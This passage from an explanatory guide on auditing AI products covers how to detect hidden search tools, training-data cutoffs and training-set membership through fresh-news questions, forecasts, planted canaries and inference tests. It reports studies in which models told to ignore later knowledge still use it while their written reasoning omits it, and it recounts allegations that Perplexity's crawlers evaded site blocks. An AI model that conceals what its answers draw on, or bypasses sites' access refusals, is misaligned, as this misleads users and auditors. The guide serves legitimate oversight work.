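| Live search | Mostly right | Mostly right | Sometimes right | End date keeps pace with the calendar |

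The months-old questions should cover both prominent events and obscure numbers, such as lottery results. Models tend to learn widely covered events in training, but not most lottery results. If a model can answer questions about a summer's main news but misses every lottery draw from the same weeks, a likely explanation is that its training data covers those weeks. A search tool would probably have found many of the draws too.

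A model with live search may still fail questions about facts that are only minutes old, including beacon values. Some search tools consult an index of pages that a search engine visited earlier, which may not contain the last few minutes. A beacon value is also at a web address that includes the requested time, so a product may need permission to open web addresses before it can fetch one. A correct beacon value, however, is very hard to explain without a network connection or somebody supplying the values.

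The routes can also look alike. A store refreshed every five minutes gives nearly the same answers as live search, and a search engine that is slow to visit new pages may look like a store. Repeating the test on later days helps with the second case, because even a slow index adds some newer pages each day.

### An invented audit in November 2026

A vendor sells a product as offline and declares a knowledge cutoff of January 2026. The auditor measured the model's knowledge and found that it ends in December 2025. On Thursday, November 5, at 15:00 UTC, the auditor asks ten questions about the news from each of three dates. The answers are details such as final scores, sums of money and the names of minor officials, each of which a model would guess correctly at most once in fifty attempts. The auditor also asks for a beacon value published five minutes earlier.

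| Facts from | Age | Reference model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of May | 6 months | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Monday, November 2 | 3 days | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wednesday, November 4 | 1 day | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Beacon value of 14:55 UTC | 5 minutes | Wrong | Wrong |

Late training could explain the model's knowledge of events in May, but it is very unlikely to explain its knowledge of Monday's news, since the vendor would have had to train and deploy a new model within three days. An operator could have typed Monday's news into the system prompt, but would have had little reason to include seven unrelated details of this kind.

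Live search also fits the results poorly. If the product had a search tool that answered seven in ten of these questions, it would miss all ten of Wednesday's about six times in a million. But that figure holds only if the misses are independent, and a slow search index would miss all of Wednesday's news together.

To tell a slow index from a periodically refreshed store, the auditor writes new questions and returns on Friday, November 6. The newest correct answers still concern Monday, November 2. On Tuesday, November 10, the product answers questions about Monday, November 9. A slow index should have covered later days by Friday, so a store refreshed every Monday night fits better. The auditor can ask the vendor what the product loads on Mondays. To find out which archive it loads, the auditor would need facts that exist in only one place, such as invented facts planted there.

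### When the answer is wrong

Even if the product had failed every question, it might still have had a search tool. Kale's four models were all known to have one, but only GPT-5 answered more than 70 per cent of the 288 time-sensitive questions correctly. The models could make up to two searches per question, and the questions covered matters that were not obscure, such as changes of national leader and company chief.

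Most of the wrong answers came after a search. Two annotators classified 75 sampled failures of this kind for each model. For GPT-5-mini, about 45 per cent came from badly written search queries, about 45 per cent from outdated or inadequate pages, and 11 per cent from misusing a page that had the answer. When asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, one model found a list of host cities that included Paris in 2024 but still answered Tokyo. An auditor would probably have taken that answer as a sign of outdated knowledge.

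The models usually searched a second time when the first search had gone badly. GPT-5-mini was right 84 per cent of the time when it searched once and 68 per cent when it searched twice. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 76 and 27 per cent.

How the product retrieves information also affects the chance of detection. Kale built a simple alternative that ran a Google search for every question and gave the same model a summary of the top two results. It beat the built-in search on the time-sensitive questions for all four models. A hidden system that fetches text for every request should therefore be easier to catch than one that fetches text only when the model requests it.

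The other 783 questions in *Look It Up* were about facts from before the models' cutoffs. Turning search on raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 52 to 85 per cent and Haiku 4.5's from 41 to 75. An auditor who knows how accurate a model is without search could therefore also detect a hidden search tool from unusually accurate answers about older facts.

### Forecasts that are too accurate

If a model declines to discuss events after its cutoff, an auditor can ask it for forecasts instead. The auditor picks events that happened after the measured cutoff and whose outcomes are now known, describes each as if it were still undecided, and asks for a probability. A model with access to the outcomes should make suspiciously accurate forecasts.

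The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The auditor averages it over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much hidden pages can improve the score. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its cutoff. It scored 0.244 with no web pages (lower is better) and 0.242 with pages that contained nothing from after the question opened. With about five pages per question that strongly hinted at the outcome or revealed it, the model scored 0.108. The researchers had selected questions for which at least one page gave the answer away, so a hidden source that covered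 fewer of the questions would have a smaller effect.

The effect can persist even when a model is told not to use what it learned. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions came before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model could have learned them in training, while the other 276 came after the latest cutoff, so no model could have. Each model answered in four conditions, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and with and without a request to reason step by step. Li and colleagues ran every question three times in each condition and averaged the forecasts.

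The instruction worked only partly, closing 48 per cent of the gap in the models' performance between the two groups of questions. It closed 91 per cent of the gap on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavily reported events leave a stronger trace in the weights.

Adding a request to reason step by step to the date instruction did little more to reduce the models' advantage, and the written reasoning was a poor guide to the information they had. Over 98 per cent of the reasoning texts produced under both instructions contained no reference to later events, yet the advantage persisted. The three models with special training in reasoning made the fewest such references but had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 on the Brier scale against 0.067 for the other six. An auditor who looks only for explicit mentions of recent events could miss information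 that affects the scores.

To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues looked at early forecasts by Metaculus users, who scored 0.232 on the first group and 0.243 on the second, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. They also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither could have seen, so its weaker result on the 2024 questions was probably due to missing knowledge.

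The models in this experiment had no hidden search tool, so all their excess knowledge came from the weights. To detect such a tool, an auditor has to use outcomes from after the measured cutoff, where memory should stop helping. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a statistical version of this check. It measures how strongly the model recalls an outcome by adding the probabilities the model gives to "up" and "down" as the first word of its answer, then tests whether its forecasts are more accurate when that sum is high. For Llama 3.3 70B, the effect disappeared after the December 2023 cutoff. If it had continued, the model would have been getting outcomes from elsewhere. The test needs token probabilities, which many services don't provide.

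Accurate forecasts can also come from a declared source, such as a search tool whose provider honestly but wrongly believes that it returns only information from before a certain date. El Lahib and colleagues tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions each, and found at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41 per cent of the questions on Google and 55 per cent on DuckDuckGo. Some sites had updated old pages, and others showed new headlines beside old articles or gave the wrong date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that the ranking of results can leak information even when the pages themselves are old. A search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022, put articles about conflict in the Middle East near the top.

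Forecasting skill is the hardest explanation to rule out, and it has become harder as AI forecasters have improved. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. The leading systems on ForecastBench may use search and other tools, so their results don't show how well a model forecasts from its weights alone. Even so, an auditor can no longer assume that a model knew the outcome just because its forecast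 was as good as an expert's.

One remedy is to ask mostly about upsets, events that well-informed forecasters considered unlikely shortly before they happened. A skilled forecaster who doesn't know the outcomes should get most of these wrong, while a model with access to the news could do well. The auditor also has to include some expected results, because a model that habitually predicts surprises would score well if the questions covered only upsets. If the forecasts still look too good, the auditor can go back to asking for exact figures from the same events, such as vote totals, which even an excellent forecaster could not supply.

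## Planting canaries that only one route could reach

In the invented audit of November 2026, the auditor still had to find out which archive the product loaded every Monday night. One way is to plant a made-up fact or string, which auditors call a canary, in only one archive. If the canary later appears in one of the product's answers, it must have originated in that archive.

Publishers have long set similar traps. The New Oxford American Dictionary of 2001 included "esquivalience", a word its editors had made up, and an online dictionary later listed it too. In the early 1980s Rural Telephone Service, a company in Kansas, put false listings in its phone directory, and four of them turned up in a rival's, which proved the rival had copied. Rural still lost *Feist v. Rural* in the US Supreme Court in 1991, because copyright does not protect the bare facts in an ordinary phone book.

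A canary can test either training or retrieval. A string planted in a dataset may later show that a model was trained on that dataset, but the auditor has to wait for a new model, and that model has to memorise the string. A canary on a live web page or in a document store can appear in an answer within minutes, because the model doesn't need retraining.

### Strings in training data

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) traces canary strings to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2018. Their method puts a random sequence into the training text and then checks how strongly the trained model prefers it to other sequences of the same form. The auditor ranks all the possible sequences from most to least probable according to the model. The canary's exposure is

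exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank)

Here |R| is the number of possible sequences, and rank is the canary's place in the list.

Suppose an auditor picks one of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes at random and adds the sentence "The locker code is 7302" to a training set. If the trained model ranks 7302 fifth, the exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(5) = 13.29 − 2.32 = 10.97. A model that had never seen the sentence would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of ranking the right code in its top five, which is 2 to the power of −10.97. First place would give the maximum exposure, 13.29, and 5,000th place would give 1. The digits have to be random because a model might rank a code such as 1234 highly without having seen the sentence.

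To compute the rank, the auditor needs the model's probability for every candidate, which most commercial services don't supply. An auditor who sees only text can ask the model to complete "The locker code is", but a model that ranks 7302 fifth will usually write something else. A test that uses only the model's text therefore misses much of the memorisation that exposure can measure.

A random ordering of questions can serve as a canary, just as an odd-looking string can. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that took questions from ten test sets, shuffled them within each set, and added them to a model's training text, where they made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total. A model that consistently assigns that order a higher probability than new shuffles has probably seen it, so this test also requires access to the model's probabilities.

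Another limitation of random strings is that models may memorise them differently from ordinary prose, so a model might memorise a string but not the paragraph beside it. For *MADLAD-400* (2023), a multilingual training dataset, researchers generated 80,400 canaries with little resemblance to natural text and suggested using them to study how models memorise highly unusual data.

### What it means when a model recites BIG-bench's string

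The best-known canary string belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models. Each task file contains the same long random identifier, so developers can keep their models from learning the test answers by removing every document that contains it from the training data. If some of those documents stay in, a model may later be able to recite the identifier, which would show that it was trained on text containing it.

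Several models can recite the canary string's identifier. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before its training as a chatbot. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on an AI discussion forum, adds Claude 3 Opus and, more recently, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The identifier is too long to guess, so a model that recites it without a search tool or the string in its prompt must have learned it in training.

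A model could also have learned the string from somewhere other than BIG-bench. According to the forum post, many other benchmarks put the same identifier inside their own canary strings so that an existing filter would remove their files too, and it also appeared in blog posts about AI evaluation. A model's ability to reproduce the tasks themselves is better evidence that it trained on them. In one test of 19 tasks, GPT-4-base recalled large portions of the code for four, including one on simple arithmetic, according to jmason.ie.

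The forum post also reports that Google has confirmed it removes benchmark data by methods other than filtering for the canary string. The post's author considers these methods weaker because they may miss benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagreed, saying that Google searches for the benchmark questions themselves and so also catches copies without the string. If that is right, Gemini could know the string but few of the tasks. Conversely, a model from a company that filters only by string may be unable to recite the string but still have learned the tasks from copies that omitted it.

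BIG-bench's string is also useless for detecting a hidden search tool or identifying the page it read, because a model may have memorised the string and it is on too many public pages. An auditor looking for retrieval needs a new canary.

### Cloudflare's unlisted websites

Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for site owners and sells them protection against bots, ran a test of this kind in 2025 on Perplexity, an "answer engine" that openly searches the web. The dispute was about whether Perplexity also retrieved pages whose owners had refused it access.

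In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare says it began investigating after customers complained that Perplexity could still get their content. The customers had barred Perplexity in their robots.txt files, which list what automated visitors may not fetch. Because compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, they had also set up firewall rules against Perplexity's two declared crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for it.

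Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and published no links to them. It put content on them, used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay out, and added firewall rules to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity questions about the domains. According to Cloudflare, the answers gave details of the exact content on the sites.

Two comparisons make the result more convincing. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared crawler it had linked to Perplexity, the answers became less specific and lacked details from the original pages, as one would expect if the earlier details had come from those pages. Perplexity seemed to be piecing the new answers together from other websites. Cloudflare also ran the test on ChatGPT, whose crawler read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the robots.txt ban but showed the crawler a block page, the crawler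 stopped again.

Perplexity disputed the report. Its spokesperson first called the report a sales pitch, said that no content had been accessed, and denied that the bot was Perplexity's, according to Storyboard18's *Cloudflare accuses AI startup Perplexity of bypassing anti-scraping rules* (2025). TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* covers a longer reply. Cloudflare had attributed 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day to Perplexity. Perplexity said this was unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers, and that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It also said that its traffic came from users' requests and that Cloudflare had misunderstood how AI assistants work.

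The point about BrowserBase concerns the amount of traffic. It doesn't explain how details from unlisted pages got into Perplexity's answers, which could have happened through even a single request from a rented browser. The denial that any content was accessed does contradict Cloudflare's account, but outsiders can't check which is right because Cloudflare's report shows an example without the full set of pages, questions and answers.

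Perplexity's argument about user requests is stronger. Cloudflare asked about the domains, so Perplexity may have learned from the questions where to look. The answers are therefore consistent with a system that opens a page when a user asks about it, and they don't show that Perplexity had found the sites by itself. A canary can't settle whether a site's ban on bots should also cover a visit made for a particular user, because that is a dispute about rules.

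### Reddit's marked post

The discussion site Reddit set a narrower trap, which it describes in its *Complaint* (2025), filed in New York on October 22, 2025. Reddit licenses its content to Google and OpenAI but not to Perplexity, and says it told Perplexity in May 2024 to stop taking its data. It alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit then increased forty-fold. Reddit suspected that Perplexity was getting the material from Google's search results, with help from companies that copy, or scrape, those results by the million.

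Reddit created a "test post", which it compares to a marked banknote. According to the complaint, only Google's crawler could reach the post, which appeared nowhere else online, yet Perplexity's answers contained the post's text within hours. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or its co-defendants must have scraped Google's result pages. Reddit has not yet had to prove these allegations.

If the facts are as Reddit describes them, the post's text appeared in Perplexity's answers too quickly to have come from training. Only Google's crawler could reach the post, which indicates that the text passed through Google and makes the result more specific than Cloudflare's. Reddit's conclusion still depends on two assumptions, that nobody exposed the post by accident and that scraping was the only way its text could get from Google to Perplexity. The complaint doesn't mention the wording of the queries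 or a control post that was also hidden from Google.

The canary also can't show which company did the scraping. The complaint names SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Based on figures Reddit subpoenaed from Google, it alleges that the three companies made about 3.1 billion automated visits to result pages with Reddit content in the first 13 days of July 2025, including about 1.84 billion by SerpApi. SerpApi's website listed Perplexity as a customer, but Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity Responds To Reddit Lawsuit Over Data Access* notes that the complaint doesn't specify which company supplied which data.

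Perplexity replied publicly on the day of the filing. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes it as saying that it "does not train AI models on content", and that it summarises Reddit discussions and cites them, much as people share links. Perplexity also described the lawsuit as a show of force in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI. None of this addresses the test post, which was about retrieval, because a company can retrieve text without training any models.

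In court, Perplexity argued that the law does not make it liable for merely buying scraped data. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity also objected to the number of steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing. Reddit amended its complaint and, in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), opposed Perplexity's and SerpApi's motions to dismiss.

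MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that at the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit's main claims continue. They rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical barriers around copyrighted works. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge dismissed one claim under that act and the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims, but kept a conspiracy claim. He found it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed Google's barrier, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries itself. At this stage a court has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the test post worked as Reddit says.

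The case is still open. In the latest development, Perplexity gave up trying to hire a firm that had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*. Google's own suit against SerpApi in California has gone worse. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that in July a judge rejected Google's claim over ordinary search results, and on November 9 dismissed the rest.

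### Designing a canary

For a retrieval canary, the auditor needs an invented subject to name in the question and an answer that appears only in the marked text. A page might state that the Tarnbeck Kite Society counted 48,217 kites in 2026 and that its treasurer is called Morvane. The auditor then asks how many kites the society counted and who its treasurer is. A search tool can look for the society's name, but the question contains neither the number nor the surname.

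A canary test provides much weaker evidence if the question contains the canary. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests methods for preventing leaks of private examples in a prompt, quotes the canary in its query and asks the model whether the private text contains it. A model that guesses yes or no has an even chance of being right. This approach can work for researchers who control the private text and can compare runs with and without the canary. An outside auditor usually can't make that comparison, and the quoted canary may also stay in the product's logs or memory and appear in later answers.

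The answer has to be too random to guess. If a program draws the number of kites from 90,000 five-digit numbers and the surname from a list of 2,000, there are 180 million combinations. Even after 1,000 questions, the chance of a correct guess is at most 1 in 180,000. People and language models are worse at choosing the answer than a program, because they tend to make choices that another model can predict. *ContextLeak* uses a string of 64 random hexadecimal digits as one kind of canary, which nobody could guess. It also uses false facts written by a GPT model, such as "The sun rises in the west", which any model might produce without having read it.

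Each route needs its own canary, with its own subject and answer. If the auditor puts the kite society both on a web page and in a company's files, a correct answer won't show which one the product read. The auditor should also prepare a control, a canary of the same form that the auditor never plants. If a product answers the question about the control correctly, either the marking is too lenient or the auditor's list of answers has leaked.

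The auditor must also record when each canary was planted, who could read it and when the model first answered correctly. To show that the canaries weren't written after the answers, the auditor can publish a hash of each one before the test, which fixes the text without revealing it. A computer could recover the kite society's numbers from a hash by trying all 180 million combinations, so the hashed text should include a long random string that the auditor keeps secret until the end.

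Finally, the question should reveal as little as possible about where the canary is. To test whether a product can find a page, an auditor should name the subject and leave out the web address. The question should include the address only if the auditor is testing whether the product can open a page at a known address. Crawlers can also find a new website by watching public registers of security certificates, where its domain name appears. A canary meant to be hard to find should therefore sit at a long random address within the site, not on its front page.

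### Four canaries and a control

Suppose a company buys a writing assistant whose vendor says it uses only its weights and the current conversation. An auditor invents five societies, each with its own number and treasurer. The first goes on a public web page that search engines are allowed to index. The second goes on an unlisted page with a random address, which search engines are not allowed to index. The auditor puts the third in a document on the company's shared drive and mentions the fourth in an earlier conversation on the test account. The fifth is the control and exists only in the auditor's sealed notes.

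A week later, the auditor asks about each society in ten new conversations. Only the question about the unlisted page includes a web address. The table shows the number of fully correct answers out of ten for three possible results.

| Location of the canary | Only the public page | Only the shared drive | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web page | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Unlisted web page | 0 | 0 | 7 |
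| Shared drive | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Earlier conversation | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 7 |

If only the public page produces correct answers, the product probably gets text from a search engine or from a store of text collected from the web. It doesn't seem to open addresses that users give it. The auditor can then change the number on the page and keep asking. If the answers change within minutes, the product is probably reading the live page. If the old number keeps appearing for days, the product is probably using a stored copy, which could be its own or a search engine's.

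If the product answers correctly only about the canaries planted in the shared drive, it is reading the company's files, contrary to the vendor's description. The company's own administrator may have connected the drive during installation, so the auditor should ask the administrator before accusing the vendor.

If the product answers everything, including the control, the auditor can't tell which route any answer came from. The control was never on a web page or in a file, so the list of answers must have leaked. Perhaps somebody scanned the notes and saved them on the shared drive, or the program that sends the questions also sends the expected answers for marking. The product may still have a web search tool, but the auditor can't tell from this test. The auditor has to find the leak, make up five new canaries and start again.

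### When the text never arrives

A canary can also fail because something removes it before it reaches the model's answer. A provider that respects canary strings may exclude every document containing a known one from its training data. That is the purpose of such strings, but it leaves the auditor nothing to detect. In retrieval, software may strip out a long random string because it looks like a password or a formatting error, and a model summarising the page may omit it because it seems meaningless. An invented fact in an ordinary sentence is more likely to survive, since a question about the kite society can call for the number.

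Other people's assistants might find the invented facts and repeat them as true, so the auditor should make up harmless facts about things that don't exist and take the pages down after the test.

### When the auditor carries the canary in

The auditor's own actions can also expose the canary. If the auditor checks the marked page in a browser with an AI assistant switched on, the assistant's provider may receive the text. Replying "no, it was 48,217" to a wrong answer puts the number into the conversation, and possibly into the product's memory. Even a well-worded question reveals the subject, which a search tool may pass to a search engine. It is therefore best to use each canary for one round of tests and then retire it. Once a canary is published, it can no longer test retrieval, because the report about it becomes another source.

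In 2010, Google used canaries to test its suspicion that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results. Its engineers chose about 100 search terms that hardly anyone would use and made Google return an unrelated page for each. They then used Microsoft's browser, with features that sent data to Microsoft, to search Google for the terms and click the results. Within weeks, Bing returned the planted pages for fewer than ten of the terms. Google called this copying, while Microsoft said that it learned from what its users clicked. The test showed that information could get from Google's results to Bing, but it got there through the engineers' own clicks.

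### When somebody else fetched the page

A canary shows where information came from, but often not which company collected it. Akamai, which sells protection against bots, notes that not every AI company does all of its own scraping. By its count, scrapers that try to avoid detection now generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI companies' bots. A provider may truthfully say that its crawler never visited a page and still have bought the text from a company whose crawler did.

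The page may also reach the model through a rented browser or the user's own computer. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reports in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that Perplexity's Comet browser appears to fetch pages from the user's machine when it automates tasks. The request then seems to the website to come from a person at home. A later TollBit report (2025) describes services such as Browserbase, which let an AI developer's software visit sites in a way that publishers can't distinguish from ordinary human traffic.

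An auditor who runs the marked website can give every visitor a different number, then use the number in the product's answer to identify the visit that supplied the text. The site's server logs show the network address for that visit, but the address may belong to a scraping company with hundreds of customers.

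## Testing whether a particular document was used

A canary works only if the auditor plants it before anyone copies the text. A newspaper can't do this for ten years of unmarked articles that it suspects a chatbot has already used. It needs membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data or is in a store that the product searches. Researchers call a text in the collection being tested a member and any other text a non-member.

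Training and retrieval require different tests. An article may appear only once in the training data, among billions of other texts, and so have at most a slight effect on the model's weights. Retrieved text is in the prompt when the model answers, so its influence is much easier to detect.

Studies of both kinds usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

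### Tests that need token probabilities

The oldest method is the loss test. The auditor feeds the article to the model and computes the loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token (the logarithm of the perplexity). If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the auditor classes the article as a member of the training data. This test can misclassify text that is easy to predict. A routine weather report, for example, may have a low loss even if the model was never trained on it.

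Min-K% Prob refines the loss test by averaging the log-probabilities of only the least likely k per cent of tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text raises those probabilities. Suppose a model gives eight tokens of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.9 and the other two a probability of 0.01, and gives every token of a second sentence a probability of 0.366. Both sentences have a loss of 1.01, so the loss test can't separate them. With k set at 20, Min-K% Prob averages only the two least likely tokens of the first sentence, which gives −4.61. The second sentence scores −1.01, so it is more likely to have been in the training data.

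Both tests need the model's probability for every token of the article, which most commercial services don't return. Sampling is a poor substitute because, to estimate a probability of 0.01, the auditor would have to request the same next token hundreds of times, then repeat this for each remaining token in the article.

Even with the probabilities, the tests are weak. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.59 for the loss test and 0.58 for Min-K when they were tried on single documents with 11 models whose training data is public.

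### Completing passages and filling in words

An auditor who sees only text can give the model the start of an article and compare its continuation with the original. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) compared this method with one that hides single words. To test completion, they gave each model the first 50 words of a passage from a novel and measured the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both the continuation and the original in the same order, with or without gaps.

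For the other method, Ravichander and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find words that are hard to predict from their surroundings. They hid these words one at a time and asked the larger model to fill them in. In one passage, the narrator and a man named Jack sit still "with our radar humming", and the hidden words are "Jack" and "radar". A model that has memorised the passage may supply both, while one that hasn't would probably choose a more ordinary name and noun. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model recovered at least two hidden words.

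About half the test passages came from popular books and the rest from books published in 2023, after the models' cutoffs. The table shows results for hidden character names. Precision is the share of flagged passages that came from the popular books, and recall is the share of all passages from the popular books that the test flagged.

| Model | Completion: precision | Completion: recall | Hidden names: precision | Hidden names: recall |
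|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 70% | 83% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 64% | 82% | 75% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53% | 35% | 76% | 30% |

Completion did little better than random flagging, which would have a precision of about 50 per cent. One reason may be that providers train or filter their models to stop them reciting. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times submitted 100 articles that GPT-4 had allegedly memorised. Ravichander and colleagues found that by May 2024 the models no longer reproduced these articles exactly. A model's failure to recite an article is therefore poor evidence that the model never learned it.

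They also tried to distinguish the 100 Times articles from 100 CNN articles published after the cutoff. With GPT-4, the hidden-word test had a precision of 65 per cent and a recall of 44 per cent, while the completion test had a precision of 47 per cent. Dropping the hidden words that two smaller models could also guess raised precision to 70 per cent, but the test then found only 14 of the Times articles and wrongly flagged about six from CNN.

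### Uncovering the Tells

The method in *Uncovering the Tells* is the most accurate text-only test of training data in the paper's main comparison. It relies on how a few examples from a set of documents affect a model's ability to predict the next word in another document from the same set. The examples help if the model was not trained on the documents, but if it has memorised them, the examples are more likely to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

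At each chosen point in a document, the auditor gives the model the preceding text and checks whether it predicts the next token correctly. The auditor then repeats the test with excerpts from three similar documents placed before the text. The contamination score is the number of predictions that the excerpts change from right to wrong, divided by the number they change in either direction.

For a patent text in one small model's training data, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, so the score is 11/13, or 0.85. For a patent text from 2025 that was not in the training data, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, so the score is 1/11, or 0.09.

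Only about a tenth of positions change, so testing every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document where the next token and the words leading up to it also appear in the excerpts, starting with the longest matches. They call this selection rule longest common subsequence, a name also used for a way of scoring continuations. Each position takes two calls, so a document needs up to 32 calls and a set of 100 documents up to 3,200. Choosing positions at random would take about three times as many calls to reach the same accuracy.

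The test works much better on collections than on single documents. Across the 11 models with public training data, its AUC was 0.952 for whole datasets and 0.780 for single documents. With a threshold that allowed about 5 per cent false positives, it detected 116 of 129 datasets that the models had trained on, but only about 17 per cent of individual documents. A newspaper could therefore learn more by testing a hundred articles together than by testing only its most important one.

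On five recent commercial models, the method gave no clear result. It needs a feature called prefill, which lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's reply. Some providers have withdrawn prefill for newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted it but mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, so they produced the expected token about 1 per cent of the time. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but their scores for likely training data were close to those for material from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict so many tokens correctly that the excerpts can change little. The trial cost at most $133.

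### When the test detects a date

All these tests need non-members for comparison, and researchers have often used newer texts because an older model can't have trained on them. But newer texts also differ in their subjects and vocabulary. Suppose a model's training data ends in 2024 and includes nothing from a certain newspaper. An auditor compares 500 of the newspaper's articles from 2023 with 500 from 2026. The 2026 articles mention people, prices and events that aren't in the training data, so the model's loss on them is higher. The test then wrongly classes the 2023 articles as members because of their age.

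Researchers call this problem distribution shift. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, by Duan and colleagues, drew attention to it in 2024. Lau and colleagues report that it found tests of single texts did little better than chance on real training data. Models had usually seen each text only about once, and many non-members shared long phrases with members. Das and colleagues followed with *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, whose title states its result. A blind baseline is a classifier that uses only the texts, without querying the model. If it can separate members from non-members, a membership test might also be succeeding because of differences between the texts themselves.

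The fiction experiment is open to this objection. Its members came from popular books and its non-members from books published in 2023. GPT-4 could have learned the characters' names in the popular books from reviews, summaries or film adaptations, so a correct name doesn't establish that it was trained on the novel.

Lau and colleagues also used newer texts as non-members, and a blind classifier separated their datasets with an AUC of 0.718. They therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled the training. They took two datasets that a blind classifier could tell apart perfectly, school mathematics problems and programming tasks, and trained copies of a small model on neither, both, or just one.

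| Training | Blind classifier's AUC | Membership test's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dataset | 1.000 | 0.511 |
| Both datasets | 1.000 | 0.529 |
| Mathematics only | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| Programming only | 1.000 | 0.960 |

The membership test separated the datasets only when the model had trained on one and not the other. If it had relied on differences in subject or style, it would have separated them in every row. In a larger experiment, which assigned 16 collections to training at random, the AUC for whole datasets was 0.858, lower than the 0.952 from the main comparison but well above chance. But the models in these experiments trained directly on a few small collections, so the results don't show how well the test would work on a commercial model.

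### Twenty-five models, 335 verdicts

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In 335 cases they could check the verdict against what the developers had disclosed about training. The methods were right in 201 of these cases (60 per cent), counting inconclusive results as failures, compared with about half for a coin toss.

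All three methods need token probabilities. LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores and tests whether they are higher for the suspect texts than for a comparison set that the model has not seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does without real comparison texts and has another model write imitations. CoDeC measures whether examples from the same dataset lower the model's confidence, and Lau and colleagues built their text-only test on the same idea. Adding up the results by method gives these totals:

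| Method | Correct verdicts | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | Comparison texts of a different kind; small datasets |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | Imitations too easy to tell from real text |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | Similar scores for seen and unseen parts of one dataset |

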